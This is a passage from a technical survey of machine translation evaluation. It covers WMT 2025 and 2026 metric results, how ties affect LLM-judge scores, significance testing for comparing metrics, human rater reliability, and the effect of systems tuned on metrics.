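WMT gave each language pair equal weight in 2025. The main averages cover 14 of the 16 pairs, because English–Italian and English–Maasai had no references and Lavie and colleagues reported them separately. At the segment level, measured by acc_eq with tie calibration, the old character-matching metric chrF scored 0.554 and Claude 4, prompted as a judge, scored 0.352. At the system level, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, the order reversed, with 0.789 for chrF and 0.833 for Claude 4. Soft pairwise accuracy compares how confidently one translation system can be ranked above another from the metric's scores and from human judgments.

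The next table shows the segment-level results for some of the language pairs. MetricX-25-Ref is a large neural metric trained on human ratings. The source-only sentinel ties every pair of translations, so its score is the share of translation pairs that the humans tied.

| Language pair | Source-only sentinel | chrF | MetricX-25-Ref | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 0.370 | 0.625 | 0.370 | 0.422 |
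| English–Korean | 0.460 | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.476 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.235 | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.391 |
| English–Icelandic | 0.131 | 0.730 | 0.702 | 0.519 |
| English–Russian | 0.143 | 0.492 | 0.556 | 0.283 |
| English–Czech | 0.121 | 0.550 | 0.558 | 0.281 |
| Average of 14 pairs | 0.193 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.352 |

chrF has a higher average than MetricX-25-Ref only because of Arabic. Without Arabic, MetricX-25-Ref would have the higher average, 0.552 compared with 0.549. It also scores higher on eight of the 14 pairs, though two of those leads are tiny, and has the higher median, 0.553 compared with 0.538. The invented metrics D and E show the same pattern.

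The Arabic result is a real failure by MetricX-25-Ref. The task was to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, which the human raters penalized heavily. MetricX-25-Ref could at best tie all the translations, while chrF could compare their spelling with a reference in the right dialect. A tester shouldn't drop the language for that reason, but "chrF is better at detecting the wrong dialect" is a more accurate conclusion than "chrF is better".

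Equal weights also don't give each language equal influence on the ranking. Metric scores range from 0.369 to 0.672 in Arabic, but only from 0.456 to 0.503 in Korean, because the humans tied 46% of the Korean pairs and calibration keeps every metric near or above that level. The range in Arabic is about six times as wide, so Arabic can affect the average far more. Ranking the metrics within each language and averaging the ranks would reduce this effect, but it would turn score differences of a few thousandths in Korean into differences of several places in the Korean ranking.

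English–Maasai is more extreme. Against the second set of human ratings, the source-only sentinel scored 0.673, exactly the same as MetricX-25, GEMBA-v2 and TASER-No-Ref. Their calibrated thresholds evidently turned every pair into a tie, so we can't use this language to tell these metrics apart.

The cause of the ties also varies by language. Error-free translations were a likely cause in the 2022 English–German data, but very bad translations caused them in Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could detect translations rated below 10 out of 100, using F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are bad with the share of bad translations that are flagged. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of bad translations. Many metrics scored only 76% in Arabic, the same as the source-only sentinel, which implies that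 about 61% of the translations were this bad. If these all had the same rating, they alone would tie about 37% of the pairs, which is the observed rate.

### Do ties explain Claude 4's low score?

Claude 4 scored higher than chrF at the segment level on only one of the 14 pairs, English–Korean, so no single language is responsible for its low average. Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong results surprising and suggest possible causes, such as harder and longer texts, but don't settle on one. Another possible cause, which they don't mention, is that acc_eq penalises judges that give many equal scores.

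Tie calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but can't remove them. This limitation did little harm on the 2022 English–German data, where humans tied 53% of pairs. In 2025 humans tied only 19% of pairs on average, so most ties by a metric counted as mistakes.

Suppose humans tie 15% of pairs. A metric that never ties and orders 65% of the other pairs correctly scores 0.85 × 0.65, or 0.55. A judge ties half of all pairs, regardless of whether the humans did, and correctly orders 75% of the pairs that neither it nor the humans tie. It scores 0.5 × 0.15 for matching ties and 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.75 for correct orders, a total of 0.39. The judge scores far lower than the metric, even though it is more accurate on the pairs it separates. Breaking its ties at random would raise its score to about 0.53.

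These invented results are close to the real ones for chrF and Claude 4. The prompt also made ties likely, since it asked the language models for "only a whole number" and described only four values, 0, 33, 66 and 100. Claude 4 did well at the system level, where ties matter much less because each system's score is an average over many segments. At the segment level, it did best where the human ratings had the most ties. It came first on English–Maasai (49% ties against the first set of ratings) and beat chrF on English–Korean (46%). Perrella and colleagues' experiment with coarse scores, described in the previous section, is consistent with this pattern.

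This is still an inference, because the published tables don't show how often Claude 4 tied. Ties also can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.053 on English–Czech, below the 0.121 it would have got by tying every pair. AyaExpanse-8B also falls below the all-ties score on several language pairs. Full calibration should make such results impossible, so something else in the calculation must have lowered the scores of at least these two judges, and it may have affected Claude 4 as well. Anyone with the released data could test the tie explanation by adding small random amounts to Claude 4's scores and recalculating acc_eq.

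### Good and bad references

At the system level, Claude 4 led on nine of the 14 pairs. Its largest leads were on English–Russian (0.769 to 0.542) and English–Chinese (0.847 to 0.658), where human raters placed the reference translation in the middle of the ranking or lower. A metric that compares outputs with a reference will do badly if the reference is poor.

Lavie and colleagues compared three pairs with weak references (these two and Czech–German) with five pairs where the reference ranked above every translation system. These five were English to Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese and, judging from the published figures, Japanese–Chinese. The averages for the two metrics are:

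| References | chrF | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (five pairs) | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| Weak (three pairs) | 0.699 | 0.831 |

So the winner at the system level depends on how many languages with weak references the organisers include. But reference quality can't be the only difference between the two groups. CommandR7B, a language model that judged without a reference, averaged 0.201 higher on the pairs with weak references than on the others. chrF also did very well on Czech–German, at 0.896, despite the weak reference.

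### WMT 2026: language models ahead at both levels

WMT 2026 covered 21 language pairs but asked teams with limited computing power to prioritize eight. The official results for these eight, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, again weight each pair equally. The segment-level measure was now a version of Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch had proposed.

| Metric | Segment level (PDP) | System level (soft pairwise accuracy) |
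|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best language models now lead chrF by more than 0.13 at the segment level, but too much has changed since 2025 to conclude that they have overtaken it in that time. The judges are newer models, half of the eight language pairs are new, and the human ratings come from contrastive ESA. The references are post-edited machine translations or automatically selected ones, rather than translations written from scratch. PDP also treats ties differently from acc_eq. It counts a tie as a difference of zero, which lowers the score only slightly if the humans saw a small difference, whereas acc_eq counts it as a full mistake. The 2026 results therefore fit the tie explanation,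 but better judges would produce them too.

Newer models can't fully explain the differences between 2025 and 2026, because the older metrics BERTScore, chrF and COMET-22 are the same programs in both years. At the segment level, BERTScore and chrF were almost level in 2025, with 0.553 and 0.554, but BERTScore was 0.105 behind chrF in 2026. COMET-22 was 0.015 behind chrF in 2025 and slightly ahead in 2026. The new measure, languages, ratings and references must account for these changes, though the summary doesn't show how much each contributed.

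At the system level, where WMT still used soft pairwise accuracy, all five older metrics in the table scored higher than in 2025. Much of the difference comes from the choice of languages. Four of the eight language pairs were also in the 2025 competition (Czech–German and English to Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic). The middle column below gives the 2025 average for those four alone.

| Metric | 2025, 14 pairs | 2025, four shared pairs | 2026, eight pairs |
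|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.871 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.851 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.766 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.724 |

Limiting the 2025 results to these four pairs produces most of the rise for chrF, spBLEU and BERTScore. The four pairs suited these metrics, which didn't improve. COMETKiwi-22 gains almost nothing from the selection, so its rise must have other causes. Separate results for each pair would show whether the four shared pairs changed or the new ones were easier.

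The Tencent team ran TransRubric on the same data with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge and got a PDP of 0.744, which is 0.008 higher than the same model's score with a plain prompt. Because these scores are averages over eight language pairs, a lead of 0.064 in one pair could produce the whole difference, even if the other seven were tied.

### Averages over a hundred languages or more

Averaging over more languages makes the result less sensitive to any one of them, but also makes failures easier to miss. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages and a set of human ratings, Met-BOUQuET, that covers 161 translation directions. In a macro-average over these directions, each has a weight of 0.6%. A metric with r = 0 in ten directions and r = 0.50 in the rest would average 0.47. It would beat a metric with r = 0.46 in every direction, although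 the second is much safer for someone who doesn't know in advance which languages they will need to evaluate.

A macro-average gives every language the same weight, however many people speak it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests language models in 30 languages, including Spanish, with about 560 million speakers, and Fijian, with about 350,000. Weighting by speakers instead would count Spanish about 1,600 times as much as Fijian, so the Fijian results would have almost no effect on the average.

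Burkert and colleagues instead report results for each language separately and group the languages into three tiers of ten, based mainly on how much text and digital support each has. Averaging within tiers is a useful compromise for metrics too. A tester can see where a metric fails from tier averages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.25, but not from the overall average of 0.48.

In their translation test, the model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and LLM judges compare the result with the original. Because the judges compare only English texts, they can't be stricter with Fijian than with Spanish merely because they know Fijian less well. But the score depends on both translations, so a bad translation back into English can lower the score of a good translation into Fijian.

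## When is a difference between two metrics more than chance?

The segments and systems in a test are a sample. On another sample, every metric would get a slightly different r, tau-b or mean absolute error (MAE), and two metrics with similar results might rank in the opposite order. A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that two equally good metrics would differ by at least as much as observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

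### Overlapping confidence intervals

Suppose metric J has r = 0.50 and metric K has r = 0.44 on the same 500 outputs. With Fisher's z, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.43 to 0.56 for J and from 0.37 to 0.51 for K. Because these intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Each interval shows how far one correlation might move on new outputs. But both metrics score the same outputs against the same human ratings, so their correlations tend to move together. If a sample happens to contain many translations that are hard to score, both correlations fall. The relevant quantity is the variance of the difference:

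Var(r₁ − r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) − 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

If the scores of J and K correlate with each other at 0.90, the difference of 0.06 has a p-value of about 0.0006. If they correlate at only 0.50, the p-value is about 0.12. The two confidence intervals are the same in both cases.

Two metrics can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) found this with metrics that score summaries, in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. Nearly all the metrics' intervals overlapped, but BERTScore was significantly better than every other metric at scoring individual summaries on two of three sets of human ratings.

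Some researchers have instead tested whether each correlation differs from zero. Graham and colleagues point out that such a test can't show that one metric is better than another.

### The Williams test

The p-values for J and K come from the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, in this case the human ratings. It needs the two metrics' correlations with the ratings (r₁ and r₂), their correlation with each other (r₁₂) and the number of outputs n:

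t = (r₁ − r₂) √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √( 2d(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³ )

d = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

The tester looks up t in a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For J and K, t is 3.45 if r₁₂ is 0.90 and 1.58 if r₁₂ is 0.50.

Graham and colleagues applied the test to their new ratings of Spanish–English translations. No metric significantly beat METEOR (0.484), NLEPOR (0.483) or SentBLEU-Moses (0.465), so they treated these three as joint winners. They warn against choosing a metric by its number of significant wins, because the test detects differences more easily between metrics that score translations similarly. A metric that resembles many of its competitors can therefore get more wins than an equally good one that works differently.

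The Williams test assumes that the scores are normally distributed and the outputs independent. It is also designed for a single Pearson correlation, so it isn't clear that it works for an average of per-source correlations.

### Why outputs aren't independent

Suppose 20 systems each translate ten sources, which gives 200 outputs. Metric J is closer to the human rating on every translation of seven sources, and metric K is closer on every translation of the other three. Counted by output, J wins 140 to 60, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million tests. But if K handles a name in a source incorrectly, the same error may affect its scores for all 20 translations. The data then contain only ten independent results, and seven or more wins out of ten happen by chance 17% of the time.

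Real outputs are less strongly linked than this, but the problem is the same. Outputs from the same system are also linked, because a metric may score all of one system's translations too low because of their style. Adding segments from the same 20 systems doesn't show whether a metric's advantage would hold for a new system.

### The paired bootstrap

A bootstrap simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. For a table with N systems and M sources, Deutsch and colleagues recommend drawing N systems and M sources at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester fills a new table with the corresponding human ratings and scores from both metrics, then calculates the difference between the metrics. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The difference is significant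 if this interval excludes zero. The test is "paired" because both metrics use the same draw in each repetition.

A tester can also redraw only the sources, but the result then applies only to the systems already in the test. To check how much this matters, Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly split three summary datasets into halves with different systems and sources. They calculated a 95% interval for a metric's correlation on one half and checked whether it contained the metric's correlation on the other. For average per-source correlations, the interval contained that value in 62% to 73% of trials when they redrew only sources, 72% to 73% when they redrew only systems, and 88% to 93% when they redrew both.

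They treat 95% as the target, which is too high. The correlation on the other half has its own sampling error, so a correct 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, redrawing both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, and redrawing only one gives intervals that are too narrow.

### The permutation test

The permutation test tests the hypothesis that the labels "J" and "K" are interchangeable. Deutsch and colleagues first standardise both metrics' scores so that they have the same mean and spread. They then swap the two metrics' scores for each output with probability one half, and recalculate the difference in correlation. The p-value is the share of these shuffled tables with a larger difference than the real one. They call this version PERM-BOTH because they intend its result to apply to both new systems and new sources. Other versions swap all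 the scores for a source or for a system together.

Standardising the scores would remove the offsets that MAE is meant to measure, so the tester should convert both metrics' scores to the human scale before swapping them.

Deutsch and colleagues tested how well each method detects a real difference. They compared ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference, with a weakened version that used only a random part of each summary. PERM-BOTH detected the difference most often, while the Williams test almost never did, apparently because it is weak when correlations are low. On German–English data from WMT's 2019 competition, where system-level correlations averaged 0.9, the Williams test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. That number fell to three when the researchers lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6.

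This experiment measures how often a test detects a real difference, but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist. PERM-BOTH may report false differences too often because it swaps each output separately. In the example with ten sources, separate swaps would treat J's 140 wins as independent, whereas swapping all of a source's outputs together would not.

Being interchangeable is also a stronger condition than being equally good. If a judge gives whole numbers and a metric gives decimals, swapping half of their scores leaves each shuffled set with only about a quarter of the judge's ties. Neither set then resembles the judge's original scores, which matters for measures that depend on ties.

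### From pairwise tests to rank clusters

Lavie and colleagues used PERM-BOTH for WMT's 2025 segment-level ranking. They compared every pair of metrics with up to 1,000 shuffles and a significance threshold of 0.05. They checked the p-value after every 100 shuffles and stopped early if it was below 0.02 or above 0.50.

The results were turned into ranks by sorting the metrics from best to worst score. The best metric got rank 1, and so did each metric after it until one differed significantly from a metric already in rank 1. That metric started rank 2, and the remaining ranks were assigned in the same way.

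This procedure is "greedy", meaning that it never revises a decision. Suppose three metrics score 0.56, 0.55 and 0.54, and only the first and third differ significantly. The first two get rank 1 and the third gets rank 2, although the second and third don't differ significantly. Without the first metric, the other two would have shared rank 1.

Lavie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their segment-level summary, four metrics have the same average to three decimals, 0.539, but MetricX-25-Ref and baseCOMET have rank 7, while COMET-22 and rankedCOMET have rank 8. Whatever caused the difference in rank, a difference of less than 0.001 in the average has no practical meaning.

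The number of ranks also depends on the agreement measure. At the system level, soft pairwise accuracy divided the metrics into 20 clusters and ordinary pairwise accuracy divided them into 10, although the metrics' scores under the two measures were very similar. Seventh place under one measure therefore can't be compared with seventh place under the other.

With many metrics, some differences will look significant by chance. The 45 metrics in the 2025 summary form 990 pairs. If all the metrics were equally good and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 pairs would appear to differ. Deutsch and colleagues reduce this risk with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 990 tests, the threshold would be about 0.00005, which is too small to measure with 1,000 shuffles.

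### Errors in the human ratings

A significance test treats the human ratings as correct, but raters make mistakes and disagree. As mentioned in the previous section, random errors in the ratings lower the observed correlation. They increase the variance of the ratings without changing their covariance with the metric's scores:

observed r = true r × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.90 appears as only 0.64, and even a perfect metric couldn't score above 0.71.

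The correlation between two independent sets of ratings estimates their reliability. Graham and colleagues collected two sets of Spanish–English ratings, and the table compares the correlations between them with the values that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If one rating has reliability ρ, the formula predicts a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) for the average of k ratings.

| Ratings per translation | Observed reliability | Predicted from one rating | Highest possible r for a metric |
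|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | – | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The prediction is very close, so most of the disagreement behaved like random error that averaging removes. The raters were crowd workers, and a single rating from a professional may be more reliable.

Random error reduces all the metrics' correlations by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any metric, but it makes differences harder to detect. With a reliability of 0.50, J's correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and K's from 0.44 to 0.31. If r₁₂ is 0.90, t falls from 3.45 to 2.26, and the tester would need about 2.3 times as many outputs to bring it back to 3.45.

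Tau-b also falls, because errors reverse the human order of some pairs, mostly those that are close in quality. For normally distributed scores without ties, a true correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a tau of 0.71, and the observed 0.64 to a tau of 0.44. The metric then appears to order 72% of the pairs correctly instead of 86%. Errors can also give two equally good translations different ratings, and no metric can predict the order of such a pair better than chance.

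For MAE, rater error adds to the metric's own error. In the experiment on contrastive ESA described in the first section, two annotators' ratings of the same output differed by 17 points on average. If this difference came entirely from independent, normally distributed errors, each annotator's errors would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. A perfect metric would then have an MAE of about 12 against one annotator. Two metrics with true MAEs of 8 and 16 would get about 14 and 20, so the gap between them would appear to be about 6 points instead of 8.

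Systematic errors in the human ratings can change how metrics rank. If the annotators are consistently 10 points too strict, r and tau-b don't change, but a metric that is also 10 points too strict gets a lower MAE than an accurate one. A metric trained on ratings by the same people may also learn their habits, which can improve its results on all three measures.

### Human ratings that rank below metrics

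Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, treated additional human ratings as if they came from a metric. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 that more than one group of people had rated. They took one set of MQM ratings as the truth and compared both the other human ratings and the automatic metrics against it. They kept only segments whose raters they could divide into separate groups, because two sets of ratings would agree too well if the same person had contributed to both.

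The next table gives the results under acc_eq, the tie-aware pairwise accuracy, with significance clusters in brackets:

| Test set | Best human re-annotation | Leading metric |
|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | 0.589 (1) | 0.517 (3) |
| Chinese–English 2020 | 0.557 (1) | 0.507 (3) |
| English–German 2022 | 0.611 (1) | 0.593 (2) |
| English–Chinese 2022 | 0.476 (2) | 0.484 (1) |
| English–German 2023 | 0.584 (5) | 0.625 (1) |
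| Chinese–English 2023 | 0.529 (2) | 0.546 (1) |
| English–Spanish 2024 | 0.638 (8) | 0.692 (1) |

Humans led clearly in 2020, but at least one metric ranked above them on the four comparisons hardest for humans, which include both 2023 sets and the 2024 set. Humans still ranked level with or below the best metrics when Proietti and colleagues used other sets of human ratings as the truth, so one unusual set of ratings can't explain the result.

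One reading is that metrics now match human raters, which is plausible if "human" means a single annotation. With random errors and reliability ρ, a second annotation correlates with the first at ρ, while a metric whose correlation with the true values is q correlates with the first annotation at q√ρ. The metric therefore has the higher correlation if q is greater than √ρ, which is the correlation of a single annotation with the true values. With a reliability of 0.41, q only has to exceed 0.64. The average of 15 ratings would correlate with the true values at about 0.95, so it is much easier for a metric to outperform one annotation than a panel.

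The test may instead be flawed, and there is good evidence for this too. In the English–Spanish data, the human re-annotation ranked below the candidate-only sentinel, which sees only the translation and so can't check its meaning against the source. Proietti and colleagues suggest that the translations differed mainly in minor points of fluency. In the 2023 English–German data, most of the human sets shared a system-level cluster with BLEU, which may reflect poor ratings or the small sample of 145 segments.

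The agreement measure matters as well. Human sets ranked much lower under acc_eq than under soft pairwise accuracy, possibly because humans use few distinct scores and acc_eq favours continuous ones. Dilanni and Deutsch ranked two MQM re-annotations among the metrics on WMT's 2023 English–German data:

| Agreement measure | Second annotation | Third annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) | 1st (0.568) | 2nd (0.548) |
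| Pooled r | 4th (0.656) | 1st (0.722) |
| acc_eq | 5th (0.586) | 8th (0.577) |
| Per-source r | 9th (0.490) | 15th (0.459) |

The same human ratings rank anywhere from first to 15th, probably because annotators agree about serious errors but disagree about small ones, and PDP gives most weight to large differences in quality. Dilanni and Deutsch treat the human ranks as evidence for PDP, but this assumes that humans are better than metrics, which is the point in dispute.

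The results therefore show that, under certain measures, some metrics predict one set of MQM ratings as well as another annotation does. They don't establish that metrics judge translations as well as people do. Above that level, a higher score may only mean that a metric fits particular raters more closely. Proietti and colleagues mention developers who achieved exceptionally high agreement by explicitly fitting their metric to the raters.

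Better ratings would help separate the two readings. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, conclude that progress depends on skilled linguists as well as better protocols. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a proposal by Google researchers to have a second rater correct an existing MQM annotation, at less than twice the cost. The existing annotation can come from a person or a machine, but if it comes from a machine, the corrected ratings might favour similar metrics.

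### Systems tuned on the metric

Some developers train translation systems to get high scores from a metric such as COMET, or use the metric to choose among candidate translations. The metric then gives those systems scores that are too high, and its agreement with human ratings falls. A significance test can't detect this, because the bias is present in every resample that includes the systems.

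Lavie and colleagues repeated their 2025 system-level test using only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. These are some of the results under soft pairwise accuracy:

| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
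| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CommandR7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so most of that lead depended on the systems that were left out. The sentinel gained even more, although developers are unlikely to tune on it. The sentinel uses the same kind of language model as COMET and was trained on similar ratings, so it may tend to score the same kinds of translations highly.

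Changing the set of systems can also affect results for reasons other than tuning. CommandR7B fell by 0.090, which tuning doesn't explain. But the metrics that developers are most likely to tune on generally rose, while the string-based metrics barely changed, which fits the tuning explanation. The comparison covers only the system level, so it doesn't show how much tuning affected the segment-level results.

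### Metrics tested on different segments

A metric can also look better because it was tested on easier segments. Suppose metric K has an accuracy of 0.72 on easy segments and 0.52 on an equal number of hard ones, for an average of 0.62. Metric J is worse on both, with 0.70 and 0.50, but it looks better than K if its developers report only the 0.70 and K's developers report the average.

Published results for the 2023 English–German data show how much the choice of segments can matter. On the full data, Dilanni and Deutsch report an acc_eq of 0.574 for COMET and 0.572 for GEMBA-MQM, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors. On the 145 segments that Proietti and colleagues kept, COMET got 0.567 and GEMBA-MQM 0.585. Someone who compared GEMBA-MQM's result on the small set with COMET's on the full set would see a lead of 0.011 for a metric that is slightly behind on the full data. (The human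 ratings may also differ a little, because the raters were regrouped for the smaller set.)

The remedy is to compare metrics only on outputs that all of them scored, and only on groups where the correlation is defined for every metric.

### Ranking metrics by the annotation they save

The August 2026 paper *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, the source of the saving ratio described earlier, ranks metrics by how much they help when a tester adds their scores to a limited set of human ratings. The estimated difference in quality between two translation systems is:

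mean human difference on rated sources + λ × (mean metric difference on unrated sources − mean metric difference on rated sources)

The last part adjusts for chance differences between the rated sources and the larger set. For a fixed λ, the metric's bias cancels because it affects both averages equally. The best λ depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones, and is zero if they are unrelated.

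Using the metric alone is riskier. In one experiment, 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a GPT-based metric, contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The saving ratio, an average squared correlation, approximates the fractional reduction in variance when unrated sources far outnumber rated ones. With L rated and U unrated sources, the reduction is the squared correlation times U/(L + U). A ratio of 0.40 therefore means a reduction of about 32% with 200 rated and 800 unrated sources.

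*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* tested the ratio on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, using a permutation test that swaps whole sources. The table shows how many pairs of metrics differed significantly on three of them:

| Dataset | Pairs of metrics | System-level r | Soft pairwise accuracy | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | 465 | 355 | 306 | 412 |
| Japanese–English 2023 | 595 | 389 | 338 | 500 |
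| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 | 300 | 234 | 225 | 247 |

The ratio separated more pairs than system-level r on every dataset, and its rankings changed less when the researchers used only some of the sources. One reason is that system-level r is computed from one point per system, which gives 11 to 17 points in these datasets, while the ratio uses differences on hundreds of sources.

It ranks metrics in a substantially different order from system-level correlations, even though its purpose is to compare systems. Its ranking is closer to those of segment-level measures, especially PDP. Testers who want to replace human ratings with a metric may therefore need a different metric from testers who want to supplement those ratings.

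The study doesn't model disagreement between raters separately, but rater error still limits how many ratings a metric can save. If the human differences have a reliability of 0.50, even a metric that predicts the true differences perfectly has a squared correlation of only 0.50 with the human ones. It would save about half the ratings, because the combined estimate still contains the raters' errors.
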